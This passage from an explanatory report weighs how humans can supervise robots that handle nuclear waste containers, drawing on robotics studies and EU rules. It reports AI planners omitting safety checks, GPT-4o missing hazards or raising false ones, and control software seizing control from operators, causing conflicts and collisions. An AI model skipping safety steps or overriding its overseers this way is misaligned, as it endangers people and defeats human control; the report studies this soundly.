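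The models also had more trouble when the safe plan needed more actions than the dangerous one. One plan had a kitchen robot add salt to a dish without checking how salty it already was. The container mission includes many such checks. Reading the number on a container and confirming the grip don't help get a vessel onto the scale, so a planner designed only to reach the goal could leave them out. Using Zhang and colleagues' method, a site could write a rule that lifting is dangerous without a confirmed grip and have a program test every plan against it, though the program would catch only the dangers that someone had listed.

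*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) proposes checking the operator's command before the model writes any plan. Software authorises the command with a set of safety conditions, requests missing information from a person, or rejects the command if it can't prevent the hazards it finds. For example, a command to "open the next container" could lead to a question about which container the operator means. If the software authorises the command, it then tests the robot's plan against the safety conditions.

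Recognising a hazard and asking for help are separate skills. In a fruit-cutting task from *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), the model GPT-4o recognised a hazard involving a person in all 100 attempts, but requested help in only 88 and finished safely in 80. It also tended to see hazards that weren't there, and correctly classified only 44% of hazard-free cases. GPT-4o is now an old model, but both errors would matter in an overnight mission. A robot may drop a vessel if it fails to ask for help, but if it asks about every harmless scratch, its supervisor will soon start approving every request.

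### Twelve search missions

Even when a robot plans well, there is still the question of whether a person should be able to step in. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested real robots with and without human intervention. Their team had tied for the top score in the final of a DARPA competition in which robots searched tunnels and caves for objects. In four earlier one-hour cave runs, the operators had driven the robots by hand only 3.6% of the time, which made the researchers wonder how much the operators contributed.

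The researchers ran twelve 30-minute missions over three days at an outdoor test site in Brisbane. In each mission, three or four robots searched for 16 objects, including ropes, helmets, drills and a mannequin representing a survivor. Some robots had tracks and others had four legs. Each day, the researchers rebuilt part of the course with fences and barrels to create new passages and dead ends.

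Two expert operators, each with about 100 hours of experience with the system, took turns. In half of the missions, the operator could intervene at any time by driving a robot, setting waypoints or telling the robots which areas to search first. In the other half, the operator started the robots and then had to leave them alone.

| | Intervention allowed | Intervention forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found | 90 of 96 | 81 of 96 |
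| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Safety stops | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

Intervention helped the robots find an average of 1.5 more objects per mission, but operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher with it. The difference in safety stops is too small to mean much, especially because one of the three events without intervention was a fall in which nobody pressed the stop button.

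The benefit of intervention varied a great deal. In one pair of missions, both teams found 15 objects, but the team with intervention reached that total eleven and a half minutes sooner. In another pair, both found all 16, and the robots on their own were four minutes faster. Intervention helped most where the robots got stuck. At one narrow gap, the operator thought a few waypoints would have got a robot through, but was not allowed to set them.

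The robots that ran without intervention still had a lot of human help, so this was not a test of robots completing a search with nobody involved. In both conditions, safety pilots followed the robots on foot and could stop one before it damaged itself or something else. One operator said knowing this made the job less stressful. The operators also checked every detection in both conditions because the software produced many false alarms.

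When intervention was allowed, the operators could also correct an object's label or position before reporting it, whereas without intervention they could only confirm a report that was already right. After one mission, an operator said that at least one point had depended on such a correction. Some of the nine extra objects may therefore be due to better reports as well as better searching.

Another weakness is that every operator did the mission with intervention first and then watched the robots search on their own. The objects stayed in the same places all day, so the operator had already seen many of them by the second mission. This may partly explain why reviews were faster without intervention, although operators would also have had more time for reviews with no robots to direct. Operators also said that watching the robots succeed made them less inclined to intervene in later missions,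 so the conditions affected each other.

Operators rarely drove the robots by any of the figures Robinson and colleagues give, although those figures are inconsistent. The researchers report an average of 2 minutes and 3 seconds of driving per mission and call this 7.6% of mission time, but it is 6.8% of half an hour. Elsewhere they put teleoperation at 1.25%. The robots worked autonomously under the operator's direction for about 70% of the time.

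The operators said that intervening was sometimes a mistake. On a separate cave run, they lost confidence in the automation and took over, which caused robots to roll over and damaged the hardware. After another mission, an operator said that taking over from the automatic door controller would probably have done more damage than leaving it alone. One also admitted to intervening more often that day because of a bad mood. A robot's software may have many faults, but a site can at least test it before the mission.

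### From searching to handling vessels

The extra objects came largely from better choices about where to search. The operators could see that the robots had missed a branch of the course, or that time was running out. The container robot has a fixed list and knows where each container is, so a supervisor would have much less to redirect. The result therefore gives little reason to expect a supervisor to improve the container inspection by a similar amount.

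Search and container handling also differ in how much time there is to correct an error. A robot that searches the wrong corridor loses a few minutes, and the operator can send it back. If a vessel starts slipping from the gripper, the supervisor may have only seconds to act. A person can make things worse in both kinds of work, but a clumsy takeover in the container store could cause the robot to drop the vessel the supervisor was trying to save.

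The robots' difficulties at narrow gaps are more relevant. The operators knew from experience where the robots would have trouble, and a short intervention there was often enough. A supervisor may similarly know which containers are hard to open. The site could schedule those containers for the day, when someone is there to help, and run the rest overnight.

### A simple test of whether watching pays

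A site can compare the errors that a supervisor is likely to stop with the harm that the supervisor is likely to cause. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses similar reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm and on what those mistakes cost. For an automated task, watching pays if

*p*(1 − *g*)*dC* > *hH*

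where

- *p* is the chance that the robot makes an error,
- *g* is the share of errors that automatic guards catch,
- *d* is the share of the remaining errors that the supervisor stops,
- *C* is the cost of an error that nobody stops,
- *h* is the chance that the supervisor intervenes harmfully, and
- *H* is the cost of a harmful intervention.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the robot makes an error with 2% of containers (*p* = 0.02) and the guards catch 80% of these errors (*g* = 0.8). The supervisor intervenes harmfully once in 1,000 containers (*h* = 0.001), and an error and a harmful intervention each cause 100 units of harm. The expected harm from intervention is then 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 units per container.

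If the supervisor stops half of the remaining errors, watching saves 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.2 units per container, which is more than the harm. If the supervisor stops only a fifth, watching saves 0.08 units, and the site would do better without the supervisor. The break-even point is *d* = 0.25. The actual value could quite possibly be lower, because supervisors who have other work, or who have seen the robot succeed for weeks, may rarely be looking at the right moment.

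Better guards make watching less worthwhile. If they catch 95% of errors instead of 80%, even a perfect supervisor saves only 0.1 units per container, which is just enough to break even. The formula also leaves out the cost of the supervisor's time. In the example with *d* = 0.5, watching has a net benefit of 0.1 units per container, so at four containers an hour it is no longer worthwhile if the supervisor's time costs more than 0.4 units an hour.

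A more serious failure does not automatically favour watching the robot, because a bad takeover could cause the same failure. If dropping a vessel means a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the benefit of stopping an error is ten times greater, but so is *H*, and the break-even point stays the same.

Restricting the supervisor's options can help more. Suppose the supervisor can order the robot to set the vessel down but can't take manual control during a lift, and this restriction cuts harmful interventions to one in 10,000. Watching then does more good than harm if the supervisor stops more than 2.5% of the remaining errors. The restriction might also lower *d*, because some errors need manual correction, but *d* would have to fall a long way to cancel the benefit.

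The hardest part is finding realistic numbers. A site can estimate *p* and *g* by running the robot with empty containers, but harmful interventions are rare. To be about 95% confident that *h* is below 0.001, the site would need roughly 3,000 supervised containers without any harmful interventions, or 75 nights of work. The test is still useful with rough estimates, because managers have to state how many errors they expect the supervisor to stop. It also works for single tasks, so a site might decide to watch the lifts and leave the leak tests unattended.

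### Automate the repeated work, teleoperate the new

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) is one of the most detailed recent proposals for dividing such work between people and robots. It covers how robots could maintain large groups of computers in orbit. A one-megawatt installation would need roughly 400 standard maintenance operations a year, most of them planned replacements of ageing parts. Nobody has built such an installation, and the figures are design assumptions.

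Turyshev divides the work by how repeatable it is, how uncertain the shapes and positions are, how fast someone has to respond and how bad a failure would be. Robots would make frequent replacements autonomously after a person had approved the task plan. For unfamiliar mechanical work, a person would control the robot directly, while the robot limited its force and avoided collisions. Several robots with special tools, or astronauts on a short visit, would deal with stuck connectors and bent latches. Turyshev regards fully autonomous repair of badly deformed structures as speculative.

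To replace a computer cartridge, the robot first confirms that it has the right spare. It moves the computing work elsewhere, cuts off the power and coolant, and uses independent sensors to confirm that the cartridge is safe to handle. It takes hold of the cartridge before releasing the latches, so the cartridge can't float away if the next step fails. After the exchange, the robot tests the connections, and the new cartridge runs on a separate network before joining the others. If a step fails, the cartridge has to stay held in place and electrically safe, even if the robot has lost contact with the ground.

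This resembles the container mission, with one approval, a fixed order and a safe ending for each failure. A supervisor would have the least to do during the repeated work, and so the most time to become inattentive. But with so many operations, even a small failure rate regularly produces difficult jobs. Turyshev counts an operation as an exception if it needs outside help, though the robots may first retry, change tools or help each other. If 99% of operations succeed without outside help, Turyshev calculates that a one-megawatt installation has four exceptions a year and a one-gigawatt installation has 4,000. Turyshev therefore wants no more than one exception in 1,000 operations at first, and eventually one in 10,000.

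If the robot ran every night, it would inspect 14,600 containers a year at the container store. If one container in 100 caused an exception, someone would have to sort out 146 problems a year, or about three a week. At one in 1,000, there would be about 15 a year. The store's operators have to plan for this work when they decide how many containers the robot will inspect unattended.

Turyshev proposes making automation easier by designing hardware with standard connections and parts that a robot can reach, rather than relying on AI to handle equipment that is hard to maintain. A nuclear site can do the same with new containers, for instance by giving them a handle that fits the gripper in only one position. It can't redesign the containers that workers packed with waste decades ago. Those may be rusty, dented or wrongly labelled, and opening each one may be a different mechanical task.

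## Can a supervisor step in soon enough?

Old containers in poor condition are a good reason to keep a supervisor at the screen. But the supervisor can prevent damage only if a command reaches the robot between the first visible sign of trouble and the damage. A site can estimate whether the command will arrive in time by adding up the delays between that first sign and the robot's receiving the command.

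### A time budget for stopping an arm

Suppose a gripper is moving towards a container, and the camera shows that it is too low and will hit the side. Five things have to happen before the arm stands still:

1. The picture takes *d*₂ seconds to reach the supervisor.
2. The supervisor takes *n* seconds to notice the fault.
3. The supervisor takes *k* seconds to decide what to do and press the stop button.
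4. The command takes *d*₁ seconds to reach the robot.
5. The arm takes *b* seconds to stop.

If the arm moves at speed *v* until the command arrives and then slows down steadily, it travels

*v*(*d*₂ + *n* + *k* + *d*₁) + *vb*/2

The last part is halved because the arm's average speed while braking is half of *v*.

This example assumes that the arm moves at 10 centimetres per second and stops in 0.2 seconds, and that a supervisor already watching the right screen needs 0.8 seconds to notice the fault and 0.7 seconds to decide. These values are illustrative, and a site would have to measure its own. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, by Crandall and Goodrich, gives round-trip delays of about 0.5 seconds between their laptop and a robot in the same wireless network, and about 5 seconds between the Earth and the Moon. A radio signal needs only 2.6 seconds for the round trip to the Moon, so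 equipment along the way presumably adds the rest.

| Distance the arm travels | 0.5-second delay | 5-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| While signals are on their way | 5 cm | 50 cm |
| While the supervisor notices and decides | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| While the arm slows down | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| Total | 21 cm | 66 cm |

If the fault becomes visible when the gripper is 30 centimetres from the container, the arm stops 9 centimetres short with the short delay. With the long delay, the gripper hits the container after 3 seconds, and the stop command arrives 3.5 seconds later. If the delay is the same in both directions, the supervisor first sees the fault 2.5 seconds after it appears, when the gripper is 5 centimetres from the container.

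With the short delay, the arm travels most of the distance while the supervisor is reacting. A better network that cut the round trip to 0.1 seconds would shorten the distance by 4 centimetres, and so would an alarm that halved the time needed to notice the fault. The alarm would help far more if the supervisor were busy with something else. Someone who glances at the screen every 20 seconds will look, on average, 10 seconds after the fault begins, and the arm travels another metre in that time.

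### When only an automatic guard can prevent contact

Even if the supervisor noticed and decided instantly, the arm would travel 6 centimetres with the short delay and 51 with the long one. If the fault appears closer to the container than that, only an automatic guard can prevent contact. With the short delay, a supervisor expecting trouble might stop the arm in time if the fault appears between 6 and 21 centimetres away, but a site should not rely on this.

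Moving the arm more slowly shortens the distance it travels before the supervisor can stop it, but not the time this takes. If the arm always takes 0.2 seconds to stop, a fault has to appear at least 2.1 seconds before contact with the short delay, or 6.6 seconds with the long one, for the supervisor to prevent the contact. To stop within 30 centimetres despite the long delay, the arm could move at no more than about 4.5 centimetres per second. But the gripper has to touch the container eventually, so the supervisor cannot stop the arm in time if a fault appears in the last two seconds of an approach. A slow approach is still worthwhile because it makes an unwanted contact gentler.

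An automatic guard on the robot avoids both the network delay and the human reaction time. If it responds in 0.02 seconds, the arm travels 1.2 centimetres in that time. A force limit responds only once the gripper is touching something, so it can limit the damage, but preventing contact requires a sensor that measures distance.

Crandall and Goodrich built a guard of this kind for wheeled robots with 16 sonar sensors. The software uses the sensor readings to define a safe region around the robot and predicts where the robot will be shortly. If a movement would take the robot out of that region, the software blocks it, even when the command came from the operator's joystick. The guard protects only against objects the sensors can detect. A gripper needs a more complicated version because it has to touch the container. The guard could allow slow contact at the expected place and stop the arm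 for any other contact.

Designers must also decide whether a supervisor can overrule the guard by persisting. An earlier paper also titled *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) describes a robot that avoided obstacles unless the operator kept pushing the joystick towards them for long enough. This is useful if a shadow or an echo registers as a wall. Over a slow link, however, the operator may be pushing only because the delayed picture still shows a clear path. In the container store, overruling the guard should therefore take a separate, deliberate command.

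Stopping is also the wrong response to some faults. If a vessel is slipping, a robot that stops leaves it hanging, and it may keep slipping. The robot has to put it down, which takes 3 seconds from a height of 30 centimetres at 10 centimetres per second. With the short delay, the response takes 5 seconds. If each slip is visible for 10 seconds before the vessel falls, as in the earlier example, the supervisor has to look during the first 5. A supervisor who glances at the screen once a minute will see one slip in six but save only one vessel in twelve. Lifting vessels only 10 centimetres would shorten the response to 3 seconds and raise the share saved to about one in nine. A guard that began lowering the vessel as soon as it measured a slip would save a much larger share.

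### How many robots can one person supervise?

Looking away from a robot has much the same effect as a slow communications link. Goodrich and colleagues point out that an operator who turns from one robot to another adds a voluntary delay to the control of the first. The number of robots one person can supervise therefore depends on how much delay each robot can tolerate.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define two quantities for this. *Neglect time* is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. *Interaction time* is how long, on average, the person then needs to bring the robot back to its best performance. For identical robots that work independently, the largest number one person can manage is

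number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

To estimate how many robots one person can supervise, we can divide the time a robot works alone by the time it then needs from the supervisor, and add 1. The ratio is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one works alone, and the 1 counts the first robot. If a container robot can work for 12 minutes before it needs 3 minutes of the supervisor's time, the estimate is 12/3 + 1 = 5 robots.

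Each of these five robots works unwatched for 12 minutes out of every 15. Under supervised autonomy, the supervisor watches throughout, so the neglect time is zero and the estimate is one robot per supervisor. A site that gives each supervisor five robots is in effect running short unattended missions, even if it still calls this supervised autonomy.

In a team of different robots, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. Suppose the supervisor of the container robot also looks after a sorting robot, which works alone for 4 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, and an inspection robot, which works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5. The three robots would keep the supervisor busy about 73% of the time. But the team doesn't meet the requirement, because the sorting robot can work alone for only 4 minutes and the other two may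 need 8 minutes of attention between them.

### Queues and unnoticed problems

The estimate of five robots assumes that each robot needs help exactly when the supervisor finishes with the previous one. It also keeps the supervisor busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that limit would reduce the number of robots from five to three.

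Cummings and Mitchell add two kinds of waiting to the calculation. When two robots need help at once, one of them has to queue, because a person can solve only one complex problem at a time. A robot may also wait because the supervisor has lost awareness of its condition and doesn't realise that it needs help, which can last from seconds to minutes. The estimate then becomes

number of robots = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

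If each container robot waits an average of one minute in the queue and two minutes for the supervisor to notice it, the result is 12/(3 + 3) + 1 = 3 robots.

Cummings and Mitchell studied the effect of waiting times using a simulation in which one person supervised four uncrewed military aircraft. The aircraft flew planned routes on their own. The operator checked their progress, changed plans in response to unexpected events and sometimes gave the commands to arm and fire weapons. Including waiting times lowered the predicted number of aircraft one person could control by up to 67%, mainly because of lost awareness. The prediction still fell by 36% with a highly automated system that should have removed most of the queues. More automation can therefore shorten the queue without helping the supervisor notice problems sooner. The corrected figure is still an upper limit, and Cummings and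 Mitchell do not intend it as a forecast of how many vehicles a person can control in practice.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots one person could keep moving at a time. Eight people raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes, each with 18 robots available, far more than anyone could use. The average number moving was 1.46 for simple robots that stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 for robots that could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 for robots that could plan a path around them. In mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept 9.09 of the planning robots moving. In the original type of maze, but on a smaller display that forced them to scroll, they kept only 3.97 moving. The number of robots per person depends on the task and the screen as well as the robot, so a figure from a manufacturer's demonstration may be of little use elsewhere.

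Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress alone. The results were consistently too high because, in practice, people redirected robots they could see heading for a dead end, and gave robots short tasks because they did not trust them with longer ones. A site that times its container robot without a supervisor present could overestimate neglect time in the same way. The simulated robots never crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

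Having more robots per person doesn't always mean more work gets done. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simple robots, the average number moving fell from 2.54 to 0.89, because fast robots reach the next obstacle sooner. A manager could reverse this effect by slowing every robot down. Each supervisor could then look after more robots, but the site might inspect no more containers than before. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, warn against increasing neglect time in this way, and note that extra robots are useless once the task has no room for them. If the container store has only one scale, for example, a fifth robot will mostly wait its turn.

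### Switching between manual and automatic control

Under variable autonomy, a supervisor who notices a problem in time can take over one part of a job and then return the robot to automatic control. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, tested whether switching between modes works better than staying in one.

The participants guided a simulated wheeled robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back, using a camera picture and a map. Each person did this once in each of three modes, in varying order. In teleoperation, they drove with a joystick. In the automatic mode, they clicked on a destination and the robot drove there, using the joystick only to free it if it got stuck. In the third mode, they could switch between the two at any time by pressing a button.

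The researchers made each kind of control difficult in one part of the maze. In one area they added noise to the robot's distance sensor, which made automatic driving worse. In another they gave each participant ten cards and asked whether the two three-dimensional objects on each card were the same. Participants had to give the cards priority over driving. Of the 24 people who took part, 23 produced usable data.

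| | Teleoperation | Automatic driving | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 429.6 s | 483.9 s | 413.6 s |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Workload (0–100) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Switching was only 16 seconds faster than teleoperation, but it reduced collisions by more than three quarters. Most teleoperation collisions happened while participants were driving and answering the cards at the same time. With the button, they could let the robot drive while they answered the cards and take over when its sensor became unreliable. Workload was higher than with automatic driving, perhaps because participants had to keep deciding whether to switch. Many still said they preferred switching because it was more engaging.

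The maze was close to ideal for variable autonomy because each kind of control had trouble in a different, fixed place, and participants had practised with both difficulties beforehand. But a supervisor in the container store would often not know in advance which lid would jam. Even a robot that drives itself can evidently take up some of a person's attention. Participants took 33.2 seconds to answer a set of cards when they had nothing else to do, and about 39 to 42 seconds while they were in charge of the robot, with no significant difference between the modes.

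### When the robot may also switch

An operator who is busy or has lost the radio link may be unable to switch control between themselves and the robot. In *mixed-initiative* control, the robot's software can also make the switch. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built such a system and compared it with one in which only the operator could switch.

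Planning software calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination. The difference between this speed and the robot's actual speed is the error, *e*. Because robots often slow down briefly for harmless reasons, the software smooths the error with each new measurement:

*E*(new) = 0.06*e* + 0.94*E*(old)

A robot that stands still when it should be moving has an error of 0.1 metres per second. If the smoothed error starts at zero, it is 0.027 after five measurements and passes 0.07 after twenty. The researchers chose the limit of 0.07 by checking when operators in the 2016 experiment had decided to switch. In a pilot test, the software switched whenever the error passed this limit, which was far too often. The researchers therefore replaced the fixed limit with overlapping ranges for small, medium and large errors. They also stopped the software from switching while the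 robot was reversing, because whoever was driving was probably trying to free it.

When the error is large, the software switches control from the person to the automatic driver, or the reverse. This assumes that the one taking over can solve the problem and will accept control.

In the first test, 16 of the earlier participants returned to the same simulated maze, and the researchers compared their new results with their old ones. In the second test, 12 people used a real robot to search three areas of a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented victims. A box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the distance sensor, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

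| | Simulation: operator switches | Simulation: either switches | Real robot: operator switches | Real robot: either switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 43.6 | 33.2 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches per run | 10.4 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Of these, by the software | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 3.4 |

In the simulation, participants were 44 seconds faster when the software could also switch. But the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and none for four of the 16 participants, so its switches are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The comparison also used results from seven months earlier, when participants were new to the maze, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may explain part of the gain. Participants may also have been able to concentrate on the cards because they trusted the software to take over. One said that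 the robot would do something meaningful even if they neglected it completely. Such trust lowers workload but can also make people complacent.

The real-robot test is fairer because every operator used each kind of control, in varying order. Operators were significantly faster when they could switch than in pure teleoperation, which took 366.3 seconds. When the software could also switch, the average time was between those two and not significantly different from either.

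The main reason, according to Chiou and colleagues, was a conflict over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software compared their movement with the planned route to the middle of the room, rated it as poor and switched to automatic driving. The operators switched back, and the cycle could start again. After each switch, the software could not make another for a couple of seconds, but this delay was too short to prevent the conflict. Participants also took longer in runs where the software switched more often. The switches may have slowed them down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already slow.

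### Giving the software more information about the operator

Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues tried to reduce these conflicts in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) by adding two kinds of information. A webcam measures the direction of the operator's head, which is used to judge whether they are looking at the screen. Software estimates which destination the operator is driving towards, and so whether they are deliberately exploring something.

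The system is hierarchical because it checks a list of rules in order of importance, and the first one that applies decides:

1. If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving automatically, the robot continues.
2. If the operator is looking away during teleoperation and the robot is moving or is not exploring, the software switches to automatic driving.
3. If the operator is exploring by teleoperation, the software does not interfere.
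4. Otherwise, the software applies the earlier rules about speed and error.

Thirteen people used the old and new systems to drive through a simulated disaster site and inspect several points on the way.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Switches by the software | 11.62 | 5.54 |
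| All switches | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time | 283 s | 272 s |

With the new system, conflicts fell by about half, and ten people avoided all collisions, compared with five using the old one. The paper reports a p-value of 0.23 for the difference in collisions, which would not be significant, but this is probably a misprint because the test statistic implies a value of about 0.02. Time and overall workload did not change significantly.

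The new system still caused about one conflict a minute, by the experimenters' count. That may be tolerable for a wheeled robot in an open room, but hardly for an arm holding a vessel. The experiment also had no runs in which only the operator could switch, so it shows that the new software is better than the old but not that a site needs either. In the real-robot test, the button alone had worked at least as well as the old software.

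The container store would also need a different rule for when the operator looks away. A wheeled robot can keep driving to its destination, but an arm that continues a half-finished manual lift may not have an accurate estimate of how the gripper is holding the vessel, so lowering the vessel would usually be safer. The webcam measures only head direction, so it can't detect when a supervisor is facing the screen but thinking about something else.

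*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms, but its gaze-based controller adjusts control gradually. This avoids the abrupt switches that annoyed participants in the study by Chiou and colleagues. But operators may find it harder to tell how much of a movement is their own, which matters if they have to take over completely.

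### What makes a handover work?

The robot should reach a safe holding state, such as an empty gripper clear of the racks or a vessel resting on the scale, before control passes between the supervisor and the software. As with automatic shutdown, the main reason is that the supervisor does not have to hurry. The experiments support this only indirectly, because they allowed control to change while the robots were moving. In Panagopoulos and colleagues' experiment, collisions were frequent when conflicts arose in narrow spaces, where the software took control from operators who were trying to steer around obstacles. A stationary robot could not have hit anything during such a conflict.

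A robot should wait for its supervisor only if waiting is safe for that kind of machine. Cummings and Mitchell mention underwater vehicles that have to surface to communicate, for which waiting for an operator can be extremely hazardous. In the container store, the equivalent hazard is a raised vessel, so a robot that needs help in the middle of a lift should lower the vessel first and then ask. If the gripper can't lower it, the robot has no safe way to wait. The supervisor then has to take over with the vessel still raised, and the site should practise this case most.

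The supervisor also needs to know what failed. Chiou and colleagues' system sounded an alarm, announced the new mode in a synthetic voice and showed an on-screen notice whenever the software switched control. Operators could hardly have missed the switch, but the conflicts still occurred. The researchers suggest that the software should also explain why it switched, though they did not test this. An explanation might not have helped the operators who were only trying to read a sign, because the software's reason was wrong, but it would at least have shown them that the software was working towards a different destination.

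Olsen and Wood's analysis of interaction time gives another explanation for the failure. They divide this time into choosing which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command takes up little of it when someone has several robots. A larger "take control" button would therefore save little time. A message such as "Lift stopped at 4 centimetres, grip force falling, vessel back on the bench" could shorten the two middle steps, especially if it came with a recording of the last ten seconds. The message should separate what the robot measured from what its software inferred, because the force sensor may be faulty.

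Finally, it has to be clear whether the operator or the software is in control. Goodrich and colleagues wrote in 2001 that an automated system needs an unambiguous rule about who has the authority to switch, and the later conflicts support them. In the mixed-initiative experiments, the operator and the software could override each other at any time. Panagopoulos and colleagues mention a different arrangement, which Owan and others developed for manufacturing in confined spaces, where control switches only if one party proposes it and the other consents. The Idaho researchers had made a similar change after their robot confused drivers by freeing itself without permission.

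Requiring consent could leave a robot without help if nobody answers, so it works best with a holding state, in which the robot stays until the supervisor accepts control. The holding state also helps with the delay in the acceptance itself. With a five-second round trip, the supervisor's click takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the robot, and during that time the supervisor may believe they are already in control. If the robot holds still until the acceptance arrives and the supervisor's controls stay locked until a confirmation comes back, nothing moves before the handover is complete. An emergency stop should never need consent from either side.

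The same precautions apply when the supervisor hands control back to the robot. While freeing a jammed lid, the supervisor may have turned the container or left a tool on the bench, and the robot's plan won't include those changes. The supervisor should return the arm to an approved holding state and mark the steps they completed by hand. The robot should then recheck the starting conditions for its next task and move only after the supervisor has confirmed that automatic control is back on.

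## What do safety rules require of the supervisor and the robot?

The law already fixes some of these precautions. As of December 2026, a machinery directive from 2006 still governs new robots in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027 and adds rules for remote supervisors. Nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States rely more on argument and evidence, and expect a site or plant designer to show that its division of work is safe.

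### Stop, start or move to safety

The new rules on supervision concern *autonomous mobile machinery*. This is a mobile machine with a mode in which it performs its own essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. The supervisor oversees it through a *supervisory function*, which the European Union defines as remote surveillance that is "non permanent". The law therefore does not expect anyone to watch throughout. It does set conditions for the function:

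- The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- The machine must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention, including impending ones.
- The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are operational.
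- The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active.

This supervisor does less than one under supervised autonomy, who chooses tasks and corrects them. "Inspect container 14" might count as a start command, but adjusting a bad grip would not. To let the supervisor adjust the grip, the manufacturer would have to provide separate remote controls, which have their own rules. Remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if a validation signal fails to arrive in time.

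During an unattended mission, the supervisor's legal role is closer to being on call. The container robot could work all night without a person following each step, as long as the supervisory function stayed active and could alert somebody. The regulation sets no deadline for that person to respond, but leaving the robot running when nobody will see an alert before morning is hard to reconcile with the rule.

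Read literally, the condition about seeing the machine also covers the stop command, so a supervisor whose camera failed would lose the remote stop when they might most want it. The condition makes more sense alongside another requirement, that the machine's control system perform the safety functions by itself even when a supervisor is giving orders. A robot built this way would put the vessel down and stop when the camera failed.

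These rules may apply to the container robot, depending on how the engineers mount it. An arm on a carriage that travels between the racks and the bench probably counts as mobile machinery. An arm bolted to the floor does not, but it would still have to meet the general requirements. Under those requirements, foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations, and an object in the gripper must not fall when the power or the network fails. A control with several functions must also show clearly which action it will perform, which might have helped the Predator B pilot.

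The regulation's general requirements also say that emergency stops must be a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. Designers must also take account of the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This discourages the most literal form of supervised autonomy, because a job that consists of watching lifts for ten hours would be difficult to defend.

The regulation exempts machinery designed for or used in a nuclear installation only if complying could undermine the installation's nuclear safety. To claim the exemption, a site might argue, for example, that a robot that has to stop whenever its supervisory link fails could leave a vessel hanging. British sites such as Sellafield follow Great Britain's own machinery regulations instead.

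### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a broader rule. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, notice anomalies, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state, so the container robot's stop button can't simply freeze the arm in the middle of a lift.

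Article 14 matches the oversight a system needs to its risks, its autonomy and where people use it, so it does not require a person at the screen for every robot. It also requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias. This is one of its weaker provisions, because a warning in the manual might satisfy the wording, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

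No robot has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
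| AI in most other products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Article 14 will not apply directly; matching rules due in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

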